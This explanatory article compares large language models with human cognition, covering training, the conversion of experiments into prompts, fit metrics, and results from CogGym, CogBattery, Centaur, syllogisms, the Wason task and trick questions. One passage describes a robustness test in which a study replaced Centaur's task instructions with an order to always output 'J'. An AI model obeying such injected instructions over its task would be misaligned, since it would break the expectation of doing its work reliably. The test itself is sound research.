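# Similarities between the behaviour of large language models and human cognition, and what they imply for AI safety forecasting

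## What does it mean for a language model to behave like a person?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next piece of it. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Psychologists and computer scientists now give language models experiments that were once given only to people, and the answers often follow human patterns. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) mentions the classic finding that people more readily call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and that language models show the same bias. In other experiments, the models' answers look nothing like a person's.

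Researchers use similarities between language models and people to forecast whether neural networks can reach general intelligence (the ability to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people), when models will be able to do particular tasks, and how dangerous advanced systems will be. How relevant the similarities are to each forecast depends on what "human-like" means, because the term covers several claims that need different evidence.

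### How developers make a language model

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of a common tokenizer splitting "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from the text before it, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

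Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives the weights their values. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the public knows little about how developers build the most advanced models. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers released all their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on 100 billion tokens of material selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger of the two model sizes, these two stages and a short stage on long documents took about 47 days.

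Post-training took about nine. Developers train the model further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They show it example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then set it tasks that a program can check. Other models can write the example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million examples for a reasoning version of Olmo 3, all written by two other language models. Training one network to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and it means that a model's habits of reasoning can come from human writing indirectly, through one or more other models.

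Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a way to train them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, coding or logic. A program rewarded correct final answers and keeping to a set format, but not particular intermediate steps. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Responses also grew longer, and the word "wait" began to appear where the model went back over earlier steps.

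A procedure that earns reward in this way may or may not be one that a person would use. DeepSeek's researchers hoped it would not be, arguing that copying human solutions limits performance and rules out better, "non-human-like" ones. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company therefore added thousands of training examples in a conversational, human style and a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. A model's written reasoning can therefore look human partly because its developer trained it to look that way.

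### How an experiment becomes a prompt

A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of models with people, opens each prompt with an instruction to act as a participant in a cognitive science experiment. The prompt then gives the instructions that the human participants saw, the material of the trial, and the question. In one example, a ball hits a switch and a machine turns on, and the question is how much the ball caused the machine to turn on, on a scale from 0 to 100. People answer by moving a slider, while the model returns a number in a fixed format, which a program extracts. Wu and colleagues run every trial ten times and average the answers.

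Some experiments change little when converted to text, since the human participants also received only written stories and questions. Others change a good deal. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 standard psychological tasks to text, including the Stroop task, in which a person might see the word "red" in green ink and must name the ink colour. A text-only model gets the colour as a second written label and faces no time pressure. In the 2-back task, people watch letters appear one at a time and press a key when the current letter matches the one two places earlier. People have to remember the earlier letters, but the model's prompt still contains them, so the model's task is closer to searching a page.

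Psychologists have long distinguished between people's competence (an underlying ability) and their performance (what they do on a given occasion). Ku and colleagues caution that the same distinction applies to language models. A model may fail a question because of the wording or the required answer format, but pass the same question in another form.

### Five claims in one word

When someone calls a model human-like, they may be claiming any of the following:

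- Same success: the model gets about as many items right as people do.
- Same direction: a change to the task that makes people do better, or worse, moves the model the same way.
- Same errors: the model fails on the particular items that people fail on.
- Same spread: the model's answers vary from run to run as people's answers vary from person to person.
- Same process: the model reaches its answers by the steps that people use.

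Of these, success is the weakest sign of similarity, because systems as different as a pocket calculator and an accountant can both score 100% on a page of sums.

A language model can show an effect in the same direction as people but differ from them in the size of the effect and in its other errors. In the 2-back task, participants say "match" when a letter is the same as the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance and tempt people to say "match". Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models, and on average the models, like people, said "match" more often to lures than to comparable letters that weren't lures. But the models also said "match" to 33% of ordinary letters that matched nothing nearby, compared with 7% for people. In the Stroop task, a conflict between word and colour raised people's error rate by 5 percentage points and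 the models' by 37. All but three of the models answered directly, without a chain of thought, so these results are a poor guide to today's reasoning models.

Spread is easy to overlook because most studies compare averages. Suppose half of the participants rate an action 20 out of 100 for blame and the other half rate it 80. A model that answers 50 every time matches the average exactly but resembles none of the participants. Wu and colleagues find that a model's responses over repeated runs tend to cluster around one answer where people differ. For their main measure of spread, they therefore ask the model to state how a group of people would divide over the possible answers. They note that this tests how well the model predicts human variety, not how much its own answers vary.

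### Measuring the match

For questions with no right answer, such as how much blame somebody deserves, researchers cannot count errors. They usually report the model–human fit, R², which compares averages item by item. Let *hᵢ* be the average human response to item *i* and *mᵢ* the model's average, with *h̄* and *m̄* the means of these over all items. The correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

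and R² is its square. It runs from 0, when no straight line relates the two sets of averages, to 1, when one set follows the other perfectly along a line. In multiple-choice questions each option supplies a data point, the share of people who chose it against the share of model runs that did.

R² measures only how well the pattern across items matches. If people's averages on three items are 20, 50 and 80 and the model's are 40, 50 and 60, R² is 1, even though the model's ratings are much closer together. Squaring discards the sign, so ratings that ran exactly opposite to people's would also score 1. And because R² is computed from averages, it doesn't measure how much individual answers vary. To capture that variation, Wu and colleagues compute a distance between the full distributions of human and model answers, scaled so that 0 means identical.

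No model can be expected to reach an R² of 1, because human averages contain noise and would differ slightly with a second group of participants. The human reliability ceiling estimates how much of the pattern is stable. Researchers split the participants at random into two halves, correlate the halves' averages, and repeat this over many splits. Because half a sample is noisier than a full one, they then apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the correlation for the full number of participants. If the halves correlate at 0.8, the corrected value is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89, and squaring it gives a ceiling of 0.79. A model with an R² of 0.6 would then reach about three quarters of the ceiling. A model below the ceiling can still fit the group's averages better than a typical person does, because one participant would usually predict them less well than half the group does.

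Where answers are right or wrong, error consistency gives a sharper test. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare people with image-recognition networks. They start from the share of items on which two systems are both right or both wrong, *c_obs*. Some of that agreement is bound to arise by chance, and for two independent systems with accuracies *p₁* and *p₂* the expected share is

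c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The measure, a statistic called Cohen's kappa, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two systems are each right on 80% of items and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the items. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa (κ) is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. On a test of 100 items, each system would then make 20 mistakes, and 12 of them would fall on the same items, compared with 4 expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and a negative kappa means each system tends to succeed where the other fails.

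Geirhos and colleagues found that different image networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with other people, while in two of their experiments the agreement between networks and people was close to chance. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this. However, kappa, the measure of agreement, only counts whether each answer is right or wrong, so two systems that give different wrong answers to the same item still count as agreeing. It also needs items of moderate difficulty, because there are no errors to compare if a system makes none.

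### Why matching behaviour does not establish a matching process

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and what a good solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or chips. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, and the total must not depend on the order in which the shopper unloads the basket. Machines that add in different ways, or are built from different parts, can all meet that requirement.

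Many different algorithms can usually solve the same problem, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) also notes in discussing AI consciousness. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two standard methods of sorting a list, Quicksort and Mergesort. Quicksort divides the list around a chosen element and sorts each part, while Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both sort every list correctly and give identical output, so someone who compared only inputs and outputs would find no difference in success, errors or variation, and would be wrong to infer that the two methods use the same process.

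Success, direction, errors and spread all describe how outputs relate to inputs. The claim that models and people share a process is about the algorithmic level. It does not require a shared implementation, so the fact that chips are not neurons does not refute it. The claim is unusually hard to check for language models, because training finds the procedure and no programmer wrote it down. Engineers know the hardware and every weight, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, yet nobody can predict all of a model's abilities from its design, data and training objective.

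Behaviour can still be evidence against a shared process. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. However, two identical systems that erred at random would not make the same errors except by chance, so different errors don't always indicate different strategies. Systematic errors are better evidence. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in written text. Counting the letters one by one would not produce such a gap, so the errors are evidence that GPT-4 was not doing this. They also seem to result from pretraining, in which the model learned to predict likely text.

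Evidence in favour is harder to find, as a dispute over belief-tracking shows. In a test that psychologists devised for children, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child must say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed such tests but often failed when he made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no grasp of other minds. When other researchers later stated in the prompt that someone looking at a transparent bag can see its contents, many of the errors disappeared, which suggests that they came at least as much from missing knowledge about bags as from poor reasoning about beliefs. The model's success on the original tests is consistent with either explanation, and also with simple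 recall of a famous test from the training text.

Cognitive psychologists have faced the same difficulty with people for decades, and have made progress by adding evidence from reaction times, patterns of error and judgements of similarity. Each further match rules out some rival procedures. With a language model, researchers can also inspect the weights, but they still have to interpret them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some way of interpreting the internal vectors, an account at Marr's algorithmic level is trivial, because it can only say that the vectors are the representations and the network's arithmetic is the algorithm. To claim that a model and a person share a process, researchers have to identify what the vectors represent and which steps operate on them. The dispute over whether models copy human text or compute as people do is about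 these representations and steps.

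## How closely do models match people when both take the same experiments?

The best language models reproduce a little over half of the variation in people's average judgements on written problems that call for common sense. They do about as well on problems with pictures and worse on problems with video. These figures come from CogGym, a collection of 258 published experiments from 100 papers, which Wu and colleagues gave to 50 models. Participants in the experiments judge, for example, what another person believes, what caused an event, who deserves blame, what a speaker meant or how objects will move. The models came out between April 2024 and April 2026, so the results don't cover the newest systems.

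| Model–human fit (R²), averaged over experiments | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reliability ceiling | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best model, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model, only experiments suitable for a ceiling | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores best in all three columns on the full set. Wu and colleagues had enough individual answers to calculate a ceiling for only about 70% of the experiments. On that smaller set, Gemini's fit on video drops to 0.23, which is a quarter of the ceiling rather than the nearly half that the full-set figure suggests.

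The averages also cover a wide range of results. The same model can match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, even when both come from the same paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tend to match people well or poorly on the same experiments, so the poor matches are not specific to one company's model.

Physical reasoning is the weakest topic: Gemini's average R² is 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. In one of these experiments, people see an object under a cloth and pick which of two uncovered objects it is. Of 29 participants, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a table in every run. Gemini's output described the cloth's outline as a flat surface with four legs, but did not account for how cloth settles on a shape. Poor vision may partly explain the weakness, since the physical experiments often use complex,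 continuous scenes, while other topics more often use still pictures or simple grids.

Models can also differ from people on plain-text tasks. In a number game, participents see a few outputs of an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. After 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 participants thought 41 was likely. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, because all the numbers are odd. People seem to have weighed that rule against another pattern, that the numbers so far were in the teens and thirties. In another experiment, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. People gave only about 19% probability to exactly $51 and spread the rest over figures such as $500 and $1,000, apparently not taking the remark literally. Gemini put 100% on $51. Wu and colleagues picked these cases because they were extreme, so the cases don't show how common such differences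 are.

### Is the gap real?

A model could score low because the human data are unreliable or because of mistakes in converting an experiment into a prompt. To check, Wu and colleagues picked 15 experiments at random and ran them again with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, while Gemini's matched them with 0.62. The gap is therefore real on these experiments, but smaller than the gap between Gemini and the ceiling in the table, because a new group of people (usually about 30 per experiment) does not reach the ceiling either. In three of the 15 experiments, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did. In two of the video experiments, Gemini scored 0.21 and 0.15, while the new participants scored 0.92 and 0.82 respectively.

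There is little evidence that models miss human judgements because they reason better than people. Only 11 of the experiments came with accuracy figures. On those, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini also matched people's answers more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs, with a correlation of 0.72. If better reasoning were causing the mismatches, the correlation should be negative. But with only 11 experiments the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.93. Many of the other experiments ask questions with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so a model can't be more accurate than people on them.

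Contamination would instead push the scores up, because a model that read these papers during training may be recalling the human results. Wu and colleagues showed models anonymised materials from 175 of the experiments, without internet access, and asked which study each came from. Gemini gave the exact title for 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Neither model matched people reliably better on the studies whose titles it came closer to naming. But a model could learn a paper's findings without learning its title, so contamination may still have inflated the scores somewhat.

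### Same effects, different errors

Hou and colleagues gave the 13 classic tasks in CogBattery to 54 open-weight models. They compared the models' rates of particular errors with those in published human data, whereas CogGym compares patterns of average answers.

Like people, the models are prone to mistaking lures for matches in the 2-back task. But a participant who is following the task should still say "match" far more often to true matches than to lures. The difference was 37 percentage points for people and 5 for the models. Because the average model barely distinguished the two, its mistakes on lures are weak evidence that it keeps track of letters as people do.

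Confidence shows a similar split. Hou and colleagues asked two-choice questions in French and had the models rate their confidence. The models were less accurate than people (66% against 72%) but more confident (86% against 79% on average). Their ratings were also worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, as measured by type-2 AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57.

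The probabilities that each model gave to the two answer options before it wrote anything were a better guide to which answers were right than its stated confidence. In the 41 models where Hou and colleagues could measure these probabilities for enough questions, they scored 0.76, slightly above people's own ratings. Someone who asked only for a model's stated confidence would therefore underestimate how much information its outputs contain about which answers are right.

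In the wagering task, participants decide whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each decision. People who sense that they are right can bet more. Of the 54 models, 37 made the same bet every time. One of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet low. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models picked the same letter at least 90% of the time. Their bets mostly reflected a preference for one label, so they are weak evidence of whether the models can judge their own chances of being right.

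No people took the text versions of these tasks, so some of the differences may come from the conversion to text. In the 2-back task, only the three models that reasoned before answering separated true matches from lures better than people did.

### Do larger models behave more like people?

In CogGym, larger models tend to match people more closely. Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, the correlation between the number of weights and the fit to people was 0.81 on text. The trend also appears within Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, where R² on text was 0.10 with 1 billion weights, 0.25 with 3 billion, 0.35 with 8 billion and 0.48 with 70 billion.

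Newer models also fit better, but mostly because they tend to be larger. Once Wu and colleagues took size into account, release date made no reliable difference on text or images and only a small one on video. The sizes of OpenAI's models are not public, but GPT-4o, from 2024, and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on text (0.52 and 0.51), while GPT-5.2 scored higher on images (0.47, up from 0.30). Over the two years that CogGym covers, models came close to the top score on standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, while their fit to people rose slowly. One explanation Wu and colleagues offer is that developers can train models on endless generated mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, whereas a graded judgement of blame has no checkable answer to train on.

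Larger models generally score higher on CogBattery's tasks, but Hou and colleagues find that their results are not consistently closer to people's. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average, which is further than most people are.

The designs of the two studies explain much of the disagreement. One reason is that in CogBattery a model can do better than people, and so match them less closely. In its go/no-go task, the participant should respond to one colour and hold back for any other. People wrongly responded on 21% of the trials where they should have held back. The 54 models averaged 25%, but the nine largest that answered directly, each with at least 27 billion weights, made no such errors. Outperforming people is harder in CogGym, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose experiments that have no right answer or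 on which people do nearly as well as possible. Greater ability therefore tends to bring a model closer to people. Larger models also predict text better than people do, and so fit human reading times worse.

The two measures also differ in how they treat a constant shift in ratings. A model that rated everybody 20 points more blameworthy than people do could still have an R² of 1, but CogBattery would count that shift as distance.

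Overshooting does not explain every case. The excess of Stroop errors was 32 percentage points across all models but 4 among the nine largest, and most of the gap in confidence ratings also closed with size. The excess of false alarms in the 2-back task did not shrink. It was 26 points across all models and 35 among the nine largest, although with so few models the true figure for the largest could be anywhere from about 10 to 64. The largest models were still bad at this task. They also answered without reasoning first, whereas Wu and colleagues left reasoning switched on wherever a model offered it. Larger models may gain little on a task that needs several steps if they must answer at once.

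Together, the results suggest that increasing a model's size mainly makes it more capable. How closely its behaviour then resembles people's depends on how well people do the task.

### Predicting people and behaving like them

In CogGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the spread of human answers much better when it estimated how a group of participants would divide than when it answered as a participant itself. On text, the median distance from people's answers was 0.11 for its estimates and 0.29 for its own answers. The latter is no better than a program that ignores the question and spreads its answers evenly, which differs by 0.28. Two halves of the human sample differ by about 0.05. Gemini's repeated answers varied 38% as much as people's did, compared with 72% for GPT-5.2 and 10% for Claude Opus.

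Gemini evidently had information about how people differ that its own answers did not show. A person can also know how others will behave without behaving that way, as when a magician knows where the audience will look but looks somewhere else.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is about models' ability to forecast how people will behave. Researchers need that ability if they want to try out a study before recruiting anyone, and Wu and colleagues cite the paper as part of the case for using models in this way. But a model that correctly predicts that people will fall for a bias may fall for it too, resist it or make some other mistake. To find out how a model behaves, researchers have to put it in the participant's place.

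### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They compiled the records of 160 psychological experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, into a text dataset called Psych-101. A typical record gives the instructions for a game with two slot machines, then lists the machine the participant chose on each turn and the points earned. To create Centaur, they trained Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model, to predict each choice from everything before it in the record. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training score, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

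Centaur was tested on the 10% of participants whose data had been left out of its training. Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks scored 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

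Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a familiar game with flying carpets in place of spaceships, and another added a third option to games that had offered two. Binz and colleagues had excluded all studies of logical reasoning from training, and there too Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did (1.65 against 1.92, where lower is better).

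All of these tests give the model the participant's real earlier choices, which makes prediction easier than it may sound. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a game in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds reverse halfway through. A rule that repeats the participant's previous choice will predict most of their moves, because people mostly repeat themselves. But if the rule plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same option long after the odds have reversed.

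Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself in three experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In one of them, the horizon task, players choose between two options and can use early choices to explore. Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. In another game, its runs reproduced the human mixture of learning styles, not just the average. In the third, Centaur had to predict an opponent's moves and, like the human participants, did much better against people (64% correct) than against an artificial opponent (35%). Some news coverage has since wrongly presented the 64% as Centaur's accuracy across many experiments.

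Namazova and colleagues got worse results when they ran Centaur in this way. In the reversal game, Centaur switched only weakly to the better option, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but reversed more convincingly. These results were compared with a simple learning model rather than human data, which weakens them somewhat. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one, and then settle on the better option. Centaur reproduced neither pattern. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since two players can finish with similar totals after making different sequences of choices. But the horizon task is meant to measure how players balance exploring against earning, so a simulated participant that doesn't show the effect of the horizon is of little use for studying that balance.

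### Did Centaur learn the tasks or a shortcut?

Some critics doubt that even Centaur's predictions depend on the tasks. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in people's sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on understanding the task, using the four tasks it had predicted best. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the record of the trials. In another they replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. In a third they deleted everything except the participant's past key presses. They reasoned that a model that relied on understanding the task would do badly after these changes, and that a model that obeyed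 the order would answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two tasks when it had only the key presses.

The false instruction is a weaker test than it seems, because Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict what participants did. The record still showed participants pressing other keys, so a good predictor had good reason to ignore the instruction. Deleting the instructions also leaves the trials, from which a careful reader could often work out the game. The result with key presses alone is harder to dismiss, and it supports Xie and Zhu's view that part of Centaur's lead over the specialised models comes from habits in the sequence of choices. Those habits explain only part of the lead, though, because Centaur predicted people significantly better with the full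 text than with any of the altered versions.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz and colleagues had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by the time of publication. Oh and Gobet (2026) give the fullest answer to the shortcut charge in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then kept participants' choices in the record but replaced what participants saw, and what happened after each choice, with generic wording. Across 27 experiments, this removed about 76% of what the models had learned, by their measure, and left the predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone were not enough. Oh and Gobet tested their own models rather than Centaur, but they used nearly the same training data and method and covered far more tasks than Liu and Ding's four.

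Their results also show that this kind of training helps less reliably on new experiments. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one when predicting new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. Model size hardly mattered on the familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion weights, given enough added weights, matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-weight Centaur. Larger models were clearly better on the new ones. In CogGym, Centaur's fit to people was 0.42 on text, against 0.48 for the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. That comparison is imperfect, because the chat version had also gone through ordinary post-training, which may help a model to follow CogGym's answer format. Still, training on millions of human choices, mostly about learning and decision-making, did not produce a better match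 to people's commonsense judgements.

Other objections would stand even if Centaur predicted perfectly. O'Grady (2025), in a news story for *Science*, reports critics' complaint that the model can recall far more digits than a person can. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. They add that even successful prediction would not explain how people think. Oh and Gobet accept that last point. They propose using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable, which gives psychologists a target for theories that set out the steps in people's thinking.

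## Do models make the same reasoning mistakes as people?

Language models from 2022 and 2023 made many of the reasoning mistakes that psychologists have documented in people. Newer models have stopped making some of these mistakes but still make others, and they also make mistakes that people rarely make. Many of the best-known findings come from outdated models, so the date of each result matters.

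### Judging an argument by its conclusion

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The flaw is easier to see in another argument of the same form: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. People are more likely to accept the first argument than the second. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter changes people's answers when only the logical form should count. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of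 the time.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in language models. They wrote new syllogisms, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and gave them to people and to five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. People and all five models were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. People and three of the models were more prone to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions than to reject valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

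Even among arguments of the same type, people and models tended to get the same individual arguments wrong. The models also favoured their chosen answer less strongly on problems that people were slow to answer. In an easier task, people and models completed a sentence that began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both usually chose the logical ending, and content made no reliable difference to accuracy, so content seems to matter mainly when the logic is difficult.

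All five models date from 2022 or 2023. Poddar and colleagues later tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as a model's accuracy where logic and belief agree minus its accuracy where they conflict. The average bias was 10.8 percentage points. The most accurate models had a bias of under 2 points, while one of the weaker models had a bias of 46.9.

The high bias scores are hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted arguments made of invented words ("all blargs are zimons") as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree are invalid arguments, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that always answered "invalid" would be right on 78% of the first set and 26% of the second, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points even if the content had no effect on its answers. The low scores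 are more reliable, since a model can only do well on both sets by following the logic. The best models of 2025 therefore had little of this bias left, at least on short syllogisms.

Researchers have not stopped worrying about it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence of the same bias in propositional logic, which deals with arguments built from words such as "if", "and" and "or". The organisers of a 2026 competition on syllogisms made freedom from the bias part of the score, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains:

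score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE is the size of the content effect. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score, while a content effect of about 1.7 on the competition's scale cuts the score in half.

### Testing a rule with four cards

The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must pick the cards that would test the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose D and 3, and fewer than 10% choose correctly in abstract versions like this.

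People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Lampinen and colleagues found the same advantage for realistic rules in the models they tested, clearly in three of the five and marginally in the other two.

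However, the models were generally more accurate than people on this task, and their mistakes were different. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentioned. The models did this less often, but more often picked a card the rule did not apply to, such as the F. Realistic content helped both, but this does not show that both went wrong for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues add that the models' errors changed somewhat with the scoring method, and that one alternative method made some of them more like people's.

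*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) gave the task to nine newer models, four of them reasoning models, using 160 new problems. Half used rules about what people must or must not do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and half used arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. Every model did better on the rules about duties. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved all of those problems but only 70% of the arbitrary ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B solved 99% and 60%. Reasoning models have become far better than people at the abstract task, but their accuracy still depends heavily on what the rule is about.

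The problems also tested why models choose the wrong cards. People may be looking for cases that confirm the rule, or they may be matching the words in it. Adding "not" to the rule separates these explanations. If the rule is that a card with an odd number does *not* have an uppercase letter on the other side, a card showing an uppercase D could break it, so someone looking for confirmation should avoid that card. People still choose it, which suggests that they are matching words.

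Abe and colleagues conclude that the models' errors also look more like matching, but they note that on arbitrary rules, the reasoning models chose wrong cards more often when the cards did not match the rule's wording. For example, gpt-oss-120b wrongly chose the card that fitted the second half of the rule 5% of the time when the card matched the wording, and 25% of the time when the rule was negated and the card did not match. These errors, which differ from the ones that made the task famous, may come from trouble keeping track of negation.

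### Quick answers to trick questions

A rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. How much does the rice cooker cost? The answer is $80. A tempting wrong answer is $160, which comes from subtracting $40 from $200, but then the food processor would cost $200 and the pair $360. Psychologists use questions like this in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly.

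*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on 150 newly written questions of this type.

| | Correct | Tempting but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

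The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, because most of their answers made no sense. Larger models understood the questions well enough to be misled, and the largest versions of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer more often than people did. The error then almost disappeared in newer models, the opposite of what the trend from GPT-1 to GPT-3 suggested. GPT-4 was already nearly perfect more than a year before the first reasoning models appeared, so the test can reveal little about the models that followed.

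Part of the improvement came from writing out the steps. Nearly all the answers from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 included some working, while GPT-3 had answered in a few words. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong fell from 80% to 29%. The share that were correct rose only from 5% to 28%, because many of the tempting answers were replaced by new mistakes in the algebra.

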